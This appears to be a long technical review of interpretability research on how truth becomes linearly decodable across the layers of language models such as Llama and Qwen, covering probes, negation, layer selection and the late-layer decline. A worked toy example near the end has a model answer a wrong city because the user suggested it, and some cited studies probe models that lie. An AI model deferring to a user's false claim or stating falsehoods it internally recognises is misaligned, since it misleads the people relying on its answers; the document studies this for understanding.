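| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late, but well |
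| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late, and less well than A1 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late, and less well than A1 |

At layer 12, the A1 probe still had an AUROC of only about 0.65, although probes on simple facts were almost perfect well before that layer. The late rise for arithmetic makes sense if the model has to compute 37 + 15 before it can compare the result with 52.

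F3 looks like a counting task, but its curve follows those of the simple facts. Poulis and colleagues think the model takes a shortcut, since with two cities it only needs to check whether both are in the country. When they tested this by lengthening the list, accuracy dropped at three cities and was only a little lower at five, so the obstacle seems to be counting itself. The statements also get longer as the tasks get harder, and the study does not fully separate the effects of length and difficulty.

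Layer 4 is surprisingly early for the truth of simple facts to become decodable. When Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to a different model, correct one-word answers to factual questions did not rank first until about layer 15 of 32, on average. The gap may arise because the models differ or because recognising a correct pair is easier than producing one. But the probe at layer 4 may also be detecting something simpler than truth.

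### The same probe on negated sentences

Poulis and colleagues tested this by applying the F0 probes, without retraining, to the negated sentences of F1. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes sorted these sentences backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative sentences classified the negated ones well.

To explain such reversals, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that a state contains two separate truth signals:

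state ≈ topic average + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Bürger and colleagues fitted two vectors to states from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. The *general truth direction*, t_G, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated sentences. The *polarity-sensitive direction*, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. Along t_G, the AUROC for separating true from false statements was 0.98 for both sentence forms taken together. Along t_P, it was near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones.

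The equation shows when a probe will reverse. Take states with only two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and set the topic average to zero. Affirmative sentences then sit at (1, 2) if true and (−1, −2) if false, so a difference-in-means probe trained on them has the weights (2, 4). A true negated sentence sits at (1, −2) and scores 2 − 8 = −6. A false one sits at (−1, 2) and scores +6, so the probe gets every negated sentence wrong. Now shrink t_P to (0, 0.5). The weights become (2, 1), true negated sentences score +1.5 and false ones −1.5, and the probe gets them all right. In general, the average score of true negated sentences minus that of false ones is

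4 × (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

so the affirmative probe carries over to negated sentences if t_G is longer than t_P, and reverses if t_P is longer.

Poulis and colleagues measured how the two directions change with depth, as shares of the variation in the states that is related to truth:

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Polarity-sensitive direction | General direction | What the equation predicts for an affirmative probe on negated sentences |
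|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Near chance |
| 16 | falling | the larger of the two | Correct |

The last column is a rough prediction because it assumes a difference-in-means probe, while Poulis and colleagues trained logistic probes. It still fits the reversal at layers 4 to 10 and the recovery in the middle layers, where the general direction remained stronger and the polarity-sensitive one decayed. Probes for the simple tasks pointed in different directions across the early layers but in similar directions across the late ones.

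Marks and Tegmark had seen the same shift in LLaMA-2-13B in 2023. They plotted the axis that separates true from false city statements beside the axis for the negated versions. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles around layer 12 and lined up later, which matches the equation as t_G overtakes t_P.

### A signal that two names belong together

The early signal is better described as "close association", as Marks and Tegmark suggested, than as sentence polarity, the common description. Polarity alone cannot separate true from false when half of the affirmative sentences and half of the negated ones are true. Paris and France are closely associated even in "The city of Paris is not in France", so a probe that detects associated pairs will be right about affirmative sentences and wrong about negated ones.

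LLaMA-2-70B's probabilities for these statements follow the same pattern. Truth and probability correlate at 0.85 among affirmative city statements but at −0.63 among negated ones, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Probability can't fully explain the pattern, though. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts, and these probes did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth diverge.

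One way in which a network could detect a match appears in a small model that Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built and analysed. It has one layer with one attention head. Its training sequences consist of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Either both attributes are correct or both are random. At the second subject, the head combines what it reads from the first pair:

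- From the subject, it adds the attribute that the model has memorised for it and subtracts the subject itself.
- From the attribute, it adds the subject that it belongs to and subtracts the attribute itself.

The vectors cancel if the pair is correct, but four different vectors are left over if it is wrong. If each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, their sum has length 2. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum, can't yet detect this because the leftover vectors differ for every pair. Normalisation then divides the whole stream by its length. If the stream also contains a fixed part of length 1 that is the same in every run, that part keeps the value 1 after a correct pair and drops to 1/√5, or about 0.45, after a wrong one. A single cut-off between these values separates correct pairs from wrong ones. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without normalisation, no linear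 separator can do this from the model's output after the attribute. In a trained version, probes did no better than always guessing the more common label until the normalisation step.

The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and developed the truth signal abruptly after about 7,500. The signal helps it predict the second attribute, which is random whenever the first pair is wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that ordinary text gives a similar but weaker incentive to learn the signal. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance (0.0009 against 0.00044).

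They don't expect large models to use exactly this circuit, but it shows how a match signal can arise from memorised facts alone, in a model trained on sentences without a "not". A model that reads normal text also has to combine the match with the negation, which plausibly takes further layers. In Llama-3-8B, their linear classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy at all middle and late layers, with a peak at layer 11. The sentences they used were all affirmative and about which language a person speaks, so the peak may reflect t_P as much as t_G.

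### Transfer to harder tasks and other prompts

In the tests by Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on F0 at layer 25 transferred most easily to negated facts. They also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and", but failed on statements that required genuine counting. Training on a harder task didn't fix this. A probe trained on the two-city counts of F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations did better on facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 over F0 to F2, than on arithmetic with two or three operations. Any direction these probes share seems to encode a verdict the model has already reached, and the model probably reaches no clear verdict on the harder statements.

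The prompt also affects the probes. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple facts, the resulting probes were almost at right angles to those from the bare statements. Transfer from arithmetic to facts improved, with probes trained on two-operation arithmetic averaging 0.96 on F0 to F2. The question did not always help within a task, and it delayed the rise for F3.

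In their control experiments, replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop changed little, but dropping the word "Answer" made the probes similar again to those from bare statements. A meaningless or irrelevant opening line, with "Answer:" kept at the end, shifted the probes less than the question did and did not improve transfer. So the effect needs both the question and the cue to reply. This would make sense if the probe after "Answer:" reads the model's upcoming reply, as at the colon in Marks and Tegmark's prompt, while the probe after a bare statement reads a property of the statement.

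### Choosing a layer by variance

Before the study by Poulis and colleagues, many researchers chose one layer per model with a simple criterion, the ratio of *between-class* to *within-class variance*:

R = (|μ_T − μ|² + |μ_F − μ|²) / (Var_T + Var_F)

μ_T and μ_F are the average states of the true and false statements, μ is the overall average, and Var_T and Var_F measure the spread within each group. All of these are averages over the numbers in the state. With a single number per state, let true statements average 2 and false ones 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The overall average is 1, so R = (1 + 1) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. The researcher computes R at every layer and picks the highest.

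Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B in this way. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the criterion to ten Llama and Mistral models. Counting from zero, the best layer was 12 or 13 in the eight smaller models and 33 in the two versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a relative depth of about 0.35 to 0.45 in every case. In Llama-2-7B, though, only Spanish translations had a clear peak and the curves for the other topics stayed low throughout, so its "best" layer is just the highest point of a nearly flat line.

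The criterion takes little compute and needs no trained probe, but it doesn't measure the same thing as a probe. R averages over thousands of numbers, so it can be close to zero even if one of them separates true from false perfectly. It also can't distinguish the two truth directions, t_G and t_P. Both push the group averages apart on affirmative sentences, so R may be highest at a layer where half of the separation comes from association. Layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B is such a layer, according to the shares above. Poulis and colleagues also found that R peaks at different layers for different tasks.

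They conclude that the two-dimensional picture of Bürger and colleagues describes a transitional stage, since the equal split holds only at layer 12. That seems right, but it doesn't change the practical result. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can find t_G at layer 12. It also worked on sentences with "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in its training set.

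The choice of layer may explain another result of Bao and colleagues. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, one topic at a time, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they probed each model at a single layer, and in the 8B model that layer was about where the two directions cancel out, so small differences between topics could determine whether a probe succeeded. Capability may still matter, since the 70B model did well at a similar relative depth.

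Repeating the probing on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights lowered AUROC from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the signal comes from training. This control used only affirmative statements about animals, and a trained model would also pass it if the probe detected association rather than truth.

### From a readable signal to a changed answer

Poulis and colleagues did not examine whether the model uses the information their probes detect. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding a probe's direction to the states at the end of a false statement, scaled to turn the average false statement into the average true one. They measured the effect with a ratio that works like the recovery ratio, where 1 means that the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it labels a true one.

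One experiment used directions learned from city statements and their negations to intervene on Spanish translations in LLaMA-2-13B. The difference-in-means direction scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. The logistic direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. However, a direction learned from likely and unlikely endings, with no facts involved, scored 0.70 and 0.54. Because the Spanish statements were all affirmative and their truth correlated with probability at 0.95, the test could not distinguish a truth direction from an association direction.

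In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for the depth at which such interventions work best in Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models. They asked the models to judge statements with "Yes" or "No" and searched each layer, at each of the last five token positions, for a direction that controls the reply. Success was highest at the final token position. It rose sharply at relative depths of 0.60 to 0.75 and fell in the last layers, a decline discussed in the next section.

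That is clearly deeper than the peaks of the variance ratio. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, because the search rewards any direction that makes the model answer "Yes" to a false statement. Such a direction could encode the model's reply, which forms in later layers, rather than the truth of the statement.

### A definition of emergence

Claims that truth has "emerged" at some layer usually rest on a probe's accuracy on the form of sentence it was trained on. *DePass* (2025), for example, trained a classifier on the last token at every layer of several Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers. Such a curve can't distinguish truth from association, because a probe that reads only t_P would produce a similar curve on affirmative sentences.

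A stricter definition avoids this. The truth of a set of statements has emerged at a layer if a single probe, trained on states from that layer,

1. separates true from false among new statements in the form it trained on, and
2. without retraining, also separates them in a form absent from its training, where the surface cue points the other way.

Negated sentences are the natural second test for a probe trained on affirmative ones. Each form needs its own score, because a pooled AUROC can look mediocre when the probe is perfect on one form and reversed on the other. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and 1.0 within negated ones for its general truth direction at layer 49 of Qwen3-32B.

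For simple city facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the first condition holds from layer 4, a relative depth of 0.13. Both conditions first hold together somewhere between layer 10 and the middle of the model. For arithmetic, the result depends on which new form is used to test the second condition. A probe trained on single operations passes at layer 25 if the new form is a sentence about cities, but does much worse if it is a longer sum. A claim about where truth emerges should therefore name both the form the probe was trained on and the form it was tested on.

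A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Some did not transfer, and one trained on a kind of lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth datasets. Yet a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the narrow probes had missed a common direction. The same could be true of early layers. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the general direction already accounts for about a tenth of the truth-related variation, but a probe trained only on affirmative sentences is bound to miss it because the association signal is stronger. A fairer test would train on affirmative and negated sentences together and hold out a third form, such as sentences with "or". Bürger and colleagues ran this test at layer 12. Repeating it at every layer would show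 whether general truth is already readable at layer 7 or only becomes readable once its signal is stronger than the association signal.

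## The middle-layer peak and the decline in the final layers

In many experiments, probes decode the truth of a statement best somewhere in the middle of the network and less well in the last layers. The drop ranges from more than 20 percentage points to nothing, depending on the model, the statements and what the researchers measure.

### An early comparison of five layers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compared five layers in each of two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in templates from tables. For example, replacing the number in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" with one from another row of the table makes the sentence false. At each layer, they trained a classifier on the states at the last word of sentences from five topics and tested it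 on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They also tested the classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written and three people had fact-checked.

| Layer | Relative depth | Llama-2-7B, unseen topic | OPT-6.7b, unseen topic | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 83.0% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 60.3% |
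| 24 | 0.75 | 76.2% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| 28 | 0.88 | 73.2% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| 32 (last) | 1.00 | 71.1% | 64.5% | 61.9% |

Between the best layer and the last, the classifier's accuracy on unseen topics fell by 11.9 points in Llama-2-7B and by 6.5 points in OPT-6.7b. Only OPT-6.7b shows a clear peak, because Llama-2-7B did best at layer 16, the earliest one tested, and may have done even better at an earlier layer. A classifier of the same design trained on sentence embeddings from the older model BERT reached only 54.3%, so the sentences' wording revealed little about whether they were true.

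The decline varied widely by topic. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy on inventions fell from 89.4% at layer 16 to 67.4% at the last layer, while accuracy on chemical elements fell only from 69.4% to 68.1%. Topics with higher accuracy in the middle layers mostly lost more, and at the last layer all six topics scored between 67% and 76%. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models were trained on less text about chemical elements than about cities or companies.

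### Newer curves

The middle-layer peak also appears in more recent models. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (*How Context Shapes Truth*, 2026) studied four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on eight sets of statements, including political and scientific fact-checks, film plots and legal bills. For each statement, they told the model whether to answer "Yes" or "No", and labelled the run true if that answer was correct. They then trained four types of probe on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Across all models and datasets, accuracy was usually low in the early layers and peaked in the middle ones. The two smallest datasets have 500 statements each, which leaves about 100 for testing. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 4 points if each statement counts once, so only large drops in those datasets' curves are informative.

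*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares Llama and Qwen chat models with the base models they were trained from. At each layer, it measures how well a probe trained on one kind of truth (such as definitions, facts, logic or fiction) works on the others. The best layer was the same in the base and chat versions of every model, and it was always an intermediate one. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was layer 33, a relative depth of about 0.4. The base models' scores dropped more sharply in the later layers, so chat training seems to preserve some of the generalization that the last layers would otherwise lose, though the scores alone can't show why.

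For answer correctness, the peak can be much less impressive than it looks. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 30% of them correctly. Kazei trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether an answer would be correct from the model's state at the last token of the question, before it had written anything. The probes' accuracy peaked in the middle of the network.

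Kazei then trained classifiers that saw only the question, using its words, length, any year it mentions and how hard an annotator expected it to be. The best came within 2.4 points of the probe's peak on all questions and within 3.0 points on questions about events before the model's knowledge cutoff. On obscure questions, it beat the probe by 2.5 points. The probes' accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points across test splits, so these differences are too small to interpret. A question-only classifier does well because the model correctly answered 47.3% of questions from before the cutoff and 19.5% of those from after it, and nearly all of the later questions name a year. A probe can therefore predict many failures by detecting a date.

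A question-only classifier has the same score at every layer, so comparing the probe with it doesn't move the peak, but it does show how little the probe's accuracy exceeds that score. If a probe gets most of its accuracy from the type of question, the decline in the late layers could also be because they carry less information about the question, regardless of whether the model's knowledge of the answer changes.

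The probe has a larger advantage in other models, so it could fall further. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best question-only classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and by 21.3 on TriviaQA. But these margins use the best layer for each sample of questions, so they don't show how the probe's performance changes across layers.

### Cases without a decline

Several signals become clearer towards the end of the network. In Kazei's experiments, a probe that distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B improved steadily and peaked at the deepest layer. It also peaked at the deepest layer in Llama 3.2 3B, but in Gemma 2 2B it peaked earlier, at layer 19. Poulis and colleagues found a similar late rise in probes for the truth of arithmetic statements.

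Another is *DePass*, whose truth classifiers became more accurate with depth. The paper also gives some evidence that these classifiers detect something relevant to the model's answers. Its method splits each state into parts that come from different input tokens, then measures how much each part pushes the classifier towards "untruthful". *DePass* used this to find misleading tokens in prompts that contained false information, and masked 30% of them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 60.6% of CounterFact questions correctly without the false information, 3.3% with it, and 59.2% after the masking. An older method, which masks tokens whose own states look untruthful, reached only 16.0%, but it did better for both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Finding the misleading words in a prompt is easier than judging an arbitrary statement, so these results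 don't show that the last layers hold the clearest signal of truth.

The sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself are an exception in Azaria and Mitchell's data. Accuracy on them rose from 55.7% at layer 16 to 63.6% at layer 28, and Azaria and Mitchell write that they have no good guess as to why. One possibility is that late layers hold information about how confident the model is in its next words, which would be more useful for judging its own sentences than for judging sentences from a template. Whatever the reason, a layer chosen on one kind of sentence may be a poor choice for another.

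In that experiment, the last layer scored 1.75 points lower than layer 28. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n sentences is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for layer 28 is √(0.636 × 0.364 / 245) = 0.031, or about 3 points. Another sample of 245 sentences could therefore easily change either accuracy by more than the gap between them.

This calculation is slightly unfair because both classifiers judged the same sentences, so only the sentences they disagreed on can show which layer is better. A gap of 1.75 points is about four sentences out of 245. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the classifiers disagreed on exactly four sentences and layer 28 was right on all of them. Even then, if the two layers were equally good, the probability that one of them would be right on all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. It is more likely that they disagreed on something like 30 sentences,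 with layer 28 right on 17 and the other layer right on 13, which is an unremarkable split for 30 coin tosses.

Azaria and Mitchell report that layer 28's lead over the other layers is statistically significant (p < 0.05). They trained each classifier 14 times, and the test probably compared those runs. If so, it shows that layer 28 would score highest again if they retrained the classifiers and tested them on the same 245 sentences, but not that it would score highest on new ones. If two classifiers disagree on 15% of sentences, a two-point gap in accuracy needs about 1,500 sentences to reach two standard errors.

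The 11.9-point drop in Llama-2-7B easily passes this test. It is based on thousands of sentences, and all six topics scored lower at the last layer than at layer 16. For chemical elements, though, the drop was 1.3 points on 930 sentences, which is within one standard error.

### Three measurements that people call a decline

Researchers use the word "decline" for three different results, and each can occur without the others.

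| What falls | How researchers measure it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same kind of data | Train and test a new probe at each layer on statements from one dataset | Adarsh and colleagues; Kazei |
| Transfer to new data | Train a probe at each layer on some topics or kinds of truth and test it on others | Azaria and Mitchell; *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* |
| Variance explained | Compute how much of the variation among the states is related to truth | The variance ratio and the shares that Poulis and colleagues computed |

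Azaria and Mitchell always tested on a topic left out of the classifier's training data, so the decline in their figures strictly shows a loss of transfer to new topics, not necessarily a loss of truth information. The same is true of the sharper late drop in base models.

Probes can transfer less well between topics in later layers while remaining just as accurate on the topic they were trained on. Suppose that at some middle layer, true and false statements about cities differ along one direction, with their averages three standard deviations apart, and that statements about animals differ along the same direction by the same amount. If the noise is normally distributed, a probe trained on either topic has an AUROC of 0.98 on both. Now suppose that in a late layer, the directions for the two topics are 60 degrees apart, but the averages are still three standard deviations apart along each.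 A new probe trained on either topic still has an AUROC of 0.98 on that topic. But along the direction for cities, true and false statements about animals are only 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the probe trained on cities has an AUROC of 0.86 on animals.

The share of variance explained by truth can fall even if every probe works as well as before. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first encodes truth and has a variance of 1, and the second encodes something unrelated and has a variance of 4. Truth then accounts for 20% of the total variance. If later layers raise the variance of the second number to 99, truth's share drops to 1%, but a probe that ignores the second number performs just as well. Something similar seems to happen in real models. At layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* shows true and false statements thoroughly mixed along the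 two directions of greatest variance, yet probes trained and tested on the same kind of truth scored above 0.95.

Adarsh and colleagues measured how much background text widens the gap between a model's states for a true and a false answer. They took the difference between the two states and divided its squared length in a prompt with background text by its squared length in a prompt without it. This ratio usually peaked in the middle layers, from which they conclude that true and false states are furthest apart there. But the ratio can also be high because the gap without background text is small, so the gap need not be widest where the ratio peaks.

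The late drop that Yu and colleagues saw when they steered models' "Yes" or "No" replies is instead a decline in the effect of an intervention. This is to be expected, because few layers remain to turn a change made near the end into a different answer, however clearly those layers encode truth. Adarsh and colleagues could flip nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, and their interventions worked best at layers 12 to 15 of 32, earlier than in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The best depth for an intervention therefore also depends on the model and the method.

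### Why would the last layers do worse?

There are four common explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The last layers specialise in the next token | Truth fades where the next token doesn't depend on it, and whatever decides the next token becomes clearer up to the end |
| The truth direction rotates | An old probe fails in later layers, but a new one trained there works as well as before |
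| The probe overfits | In late layers, accuracy on the training statements stays high while accuracy on new ones falls, and simpler probes or more data reduce the gap |
| The probe reads the wrong token | The decline disappears at another position |

Azaria and Mitchell expected the last layer to be worse because it focuses on producing the next token. The architecture gives a good reason to expect this. Attention reads only what earlier layers wrote, so later positions can't read the state after the last layer, which serves only to predict the next token at its own position. A model may well need the information that "The sun orbits the Earth" is false, for example to predict that the text will go on to call it an old misconception. But if the model needs this a few words later, attention has to read it from an earlier layer.

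Kazei's refusal probe fits the prediction well. When Kazei translated the probe's direction into tokens with the model's output matrix, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Qwen3-1.7B nearly always begins its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe was detecting the word the model was about to write, which should be clearest in the final layers.

Adarsh and colleagues, by contrast, made sure that the model's first token was always a closing bracket, whether the instructed answer was true or false. The truth of the answer therefore made no difference to the next token at the position where they recorded the states, so specialisation predicts the middle-layer peak. The peak may be due as much to their prompt as to how models handle truth.

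*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) also compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks unrelated to truth, such as classifying and clustering texts, and found that intermediate layers often gave better results than the last one. If late layers make many kinds of information harder to use, the decline for truth needs no special explanation and is not a sign that the model is hiding something.

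The last layers may specialise without deleting the truth signal, by adding so much other information that the signal becomes a small part of the state. A probe may then miss the signal, depending on its design. Kazei's probes used only the 16 directions along which the states varied most, so they could miss a correctness signal that stayed the same size while everything else grew. Kazei tried between 4 and 64 directions to check that the results did not depend on this number, but even 64 is a small fraction of the state's 2,048 dimensions.

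**Rotation.** The studies above trained a new probe at every layer, so a rotating truth direction can't by itself reduce accuracy on the same data. It can reduce transfer if the directions for different topics rotate by different amounts, as in the example with cities and animals. Adarsh and colleagues measured a related change. For each statement, they computed the angle between the truth direction in a prompt with background text and the direction in a prompt without it. The two directions were almost at right angles in early layers. They were closest around layer 15 in the two larger models and layers 20 to 25 in the two smaller ones. For most datasets, the angle then stayed roughly constant. It grew again in the late layers of three of the four models when the background text contradicted what the model had learned in training, and also for political fact-checks.

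Angles of this kind can mislead, however. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared the angle between two probes with how well one worked on the other's data. The ordinary cosine between the probes' weights accounted for 56% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.56), and it was close to zero for most pairs, including one with an AUROC of 0.99. The cosine accounted for 98% once the researchers weighted it by how much the test states vary in each direction:

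weighted cosine = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A) × (w_B · Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test states. The result is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test statements. Two probes can differ in thousands of directions along which the states barely vary and still agree on almost every statement. Adarsh and colleagues used the ordinary angle, so some of the late rotation they saw may have little effect on a probe's scores. For simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that probes for different tasks became more similar in late layers, whereas rotation could explain a decline in transfer only if they became less similar. Rotation looks like a plausible cause of the decline for some kinds of text, but not in general.

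Overfitting is one possible explanation for the decline. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier with about 1.1 million adjustable weights on about 5,000 sentences. At layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, it scored 86.4% on its training sentences but 71.0% on the unseen topic. When they shuffled the labels, it still reached 62.5% on the training sentences. They took this as a sign that the classifier can't overfit completely and must be using real patterns. That seems right, but 62.5% is also well above the 50% expected from a classifier that can't memorise anything, so part of the 86.4% may come from memorisation. Overfitting would explain the decline only if the gap between training and test accuracy widened in the late layers, and their data can't show whether it does because they report these numbers only for layer 20.

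Results from simpler probes are evidence against overfitting as the main cause. Adarsh and colleagues' logistic probes and other linear classifiers were more accurate than their small neural networks, as one would expect if the networks overfit, but the linear classifiers' accuracy also peaked in the middle layers. Kazei's probes peaked there too, with only 16 inputs and about 630 training questions, which leaves little room for memorisation.

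Overfitting may still make the decline larger. If the late layers carry more unrelated information, a probe trained on the same number of statements can fit more accidental patterns. Specialisation would then add the unrelated information, and overfitting to it would lower the probe's accuracy. This could be tested by training the probes on more statements at every layer and checking whether the last layers catch up.

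**Token position.** Azaria and Mitchell probed the last word of each statement, Adarsh and colleagues the last token of the prompt, and Kazei the last token of the question. Kazei points out that earlier work found the clearest signs of correctness at the answer tokens, so the weak result for Qwen3-1.7B applies only to the state before the model begins to answer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives some evidence that token position doesn't fully explain the middle-layer peak. Its probes averaged the state over all tokens of a statement, which worked better than using the last token alone, and their performance still peaked at intermediate layers.

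Averaging over tokens doesn't rule out a role for position, because at each token the last layers are still preparing to predict the next one. A more informative test would compare a position where the next token depends on truth with one where it doesn't. If a prompt ends with "Is this statement true? Answer:", the next token is the verdict. If the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, the truth signal should persist to the last layer there, at least when the model answers correctly. At the full stop of a bare statement, the next token hardly depends on truth, so the signal should fade. Running both prompts on the same statements, with a probe at every layer and separate test sets from the training topics and from new ones, would separate the effect of position from the loss of transfer.

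## What it means for later layers to overwrite the truth

When a probe fails in the last layers, or a lens moves from the right answer to a wrong one, papers often conclude that later layers "overwrote" or "erased" the truth. These words can refer to four different situations:

- *Erased*: after some layer, no readout recovers the truth.
- *Outvoted*: the truth is still decodable, but later layers add more to a false answer.
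- *Re-encoded*: the truth moves to another direction in the residual stream, so an old probe fails and a new one succeeds.
- *Never formed*: the facts behind the answer are decodable, but no layer favours the correct token.

Removing a late layer can bring back an outvoted answer but not one that never formed. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how to tell the two cases apart.

### Four versions of one small model

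In a simple example, a three-layer model gets two prompts, "The capital of Australia is" (Canberra) and "The largest city in Australia is" (Sydney). Before each one, the user writes "I think the answer is Sydney", which is correct only for the second prompt. The model's residual stream at the last position holds three numbers, starting at (0, 0, 0). In the output matrix, the row for Canberra is (1, 0, 0) and the row for Sydney is (0, 1, 0), so the first number is Canberra's logit, the second is Sydney's, and the third doesn't affect the output. The example leaves out the final normalisation.

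In every version, the user's remark makes layer 3 add (0, 3, 0). The versions differ in what the earlier layers write. Each cell gives the state for the capital prompt, then the state for the largest-city prompt:

| Version | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 0) |
| Outvoted | (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0) and (−2, 3, 0) |
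| Re-encoded | (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2) | (0, 3, 2) and (0, 3, −2) |
| Never formed | (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2) | (0, 3, 2) and (0, 3, −2) |

All four versions answer Sydney to both prompts, so their outputs don't distinguish them. The re-encoded and never-formed versions even end in identical states.

The logit lens compares the first two numbers. In the outvoted version, the gap between Canberra and Sydney for the capital prompt is 2 − 0 = +2 after layer 1 and 2 − 3 = −1 after layer 3. A difference-in-means probe for "Canberra is the right answer", trained after layer 1 of the same version, has the weights (2, 0, 0) − (−2, 0, 0) = (4, 0, 0) and a cut-off of zero. It scores the capital prompt +8 and the largest-city prompt −8.

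For the patching test, we assume that layers 2 and 3 write nothing when the user's remark is absent. Copying layer 3's output from a run without the remark into the run with it removes the push towards Sydney. Copying both layers' outputs is equivalent to asking the question without the remark.

| Version | Lens gap for the capital prompt, layers 1, 2, 3 | Layer-1 probe applied at layer 3 | New probe trained at layer 3 | Gap after patching layer 3 | Gap after patching layers 2 and 3 |
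|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | +2, 0, −3 | Fails | Fails | 0 | +2 |
| Outvoted | +2, +2, −1 | Works | Works | +2 | +2 |
| Re-encoded | +2, 0, −3 | Fails | Works | 0 | +2 |
| Never formed | 0, 0, −3 | Works | Works | 0 | 0 |

Every row is different, but no single column separates all four versions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a common summary number, the accuracy of a probe minus the accuracy of the model's output on the same items. This number doesn't separate the versions either, because in all four a probe trained at layer 1 is right on both prompts and the output is right on one, a gap of 50 points.

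### Erasure requires the opposite vector

Layers can only add to the stream, and Elhage and colleagues note that information persists once added unless another layer actively deletes it. A later layer can therefore erase information only by adding the opposite vector. In the erased version, layer 2 has to add (−2, 0, 0) for the capital prompt and (2, 0, 0) for the largest-city prompt, so it has to read the truth to remove it. Layer 3's push of (0, 3, 0) would not erase the truth at any size, because it leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

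Real models do contain components that write opposites. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that six of the eight attention heads in the third layer of a four-layer model together removed about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written. They measured this with a *projection ratio*:

projection ratio = (a · b) / |b|²

Here b is the vector that a component wrote and a is the stream at a later point. For b = (2, 0, 0), the ratio after layer 2 is 4/4 = 1 in the outvoted version and 0 in both the erased and re-encoded versions. A ratio of 0 therefore shows that the original vector is gone, but doesn't distinguish erasure from re-encoding.

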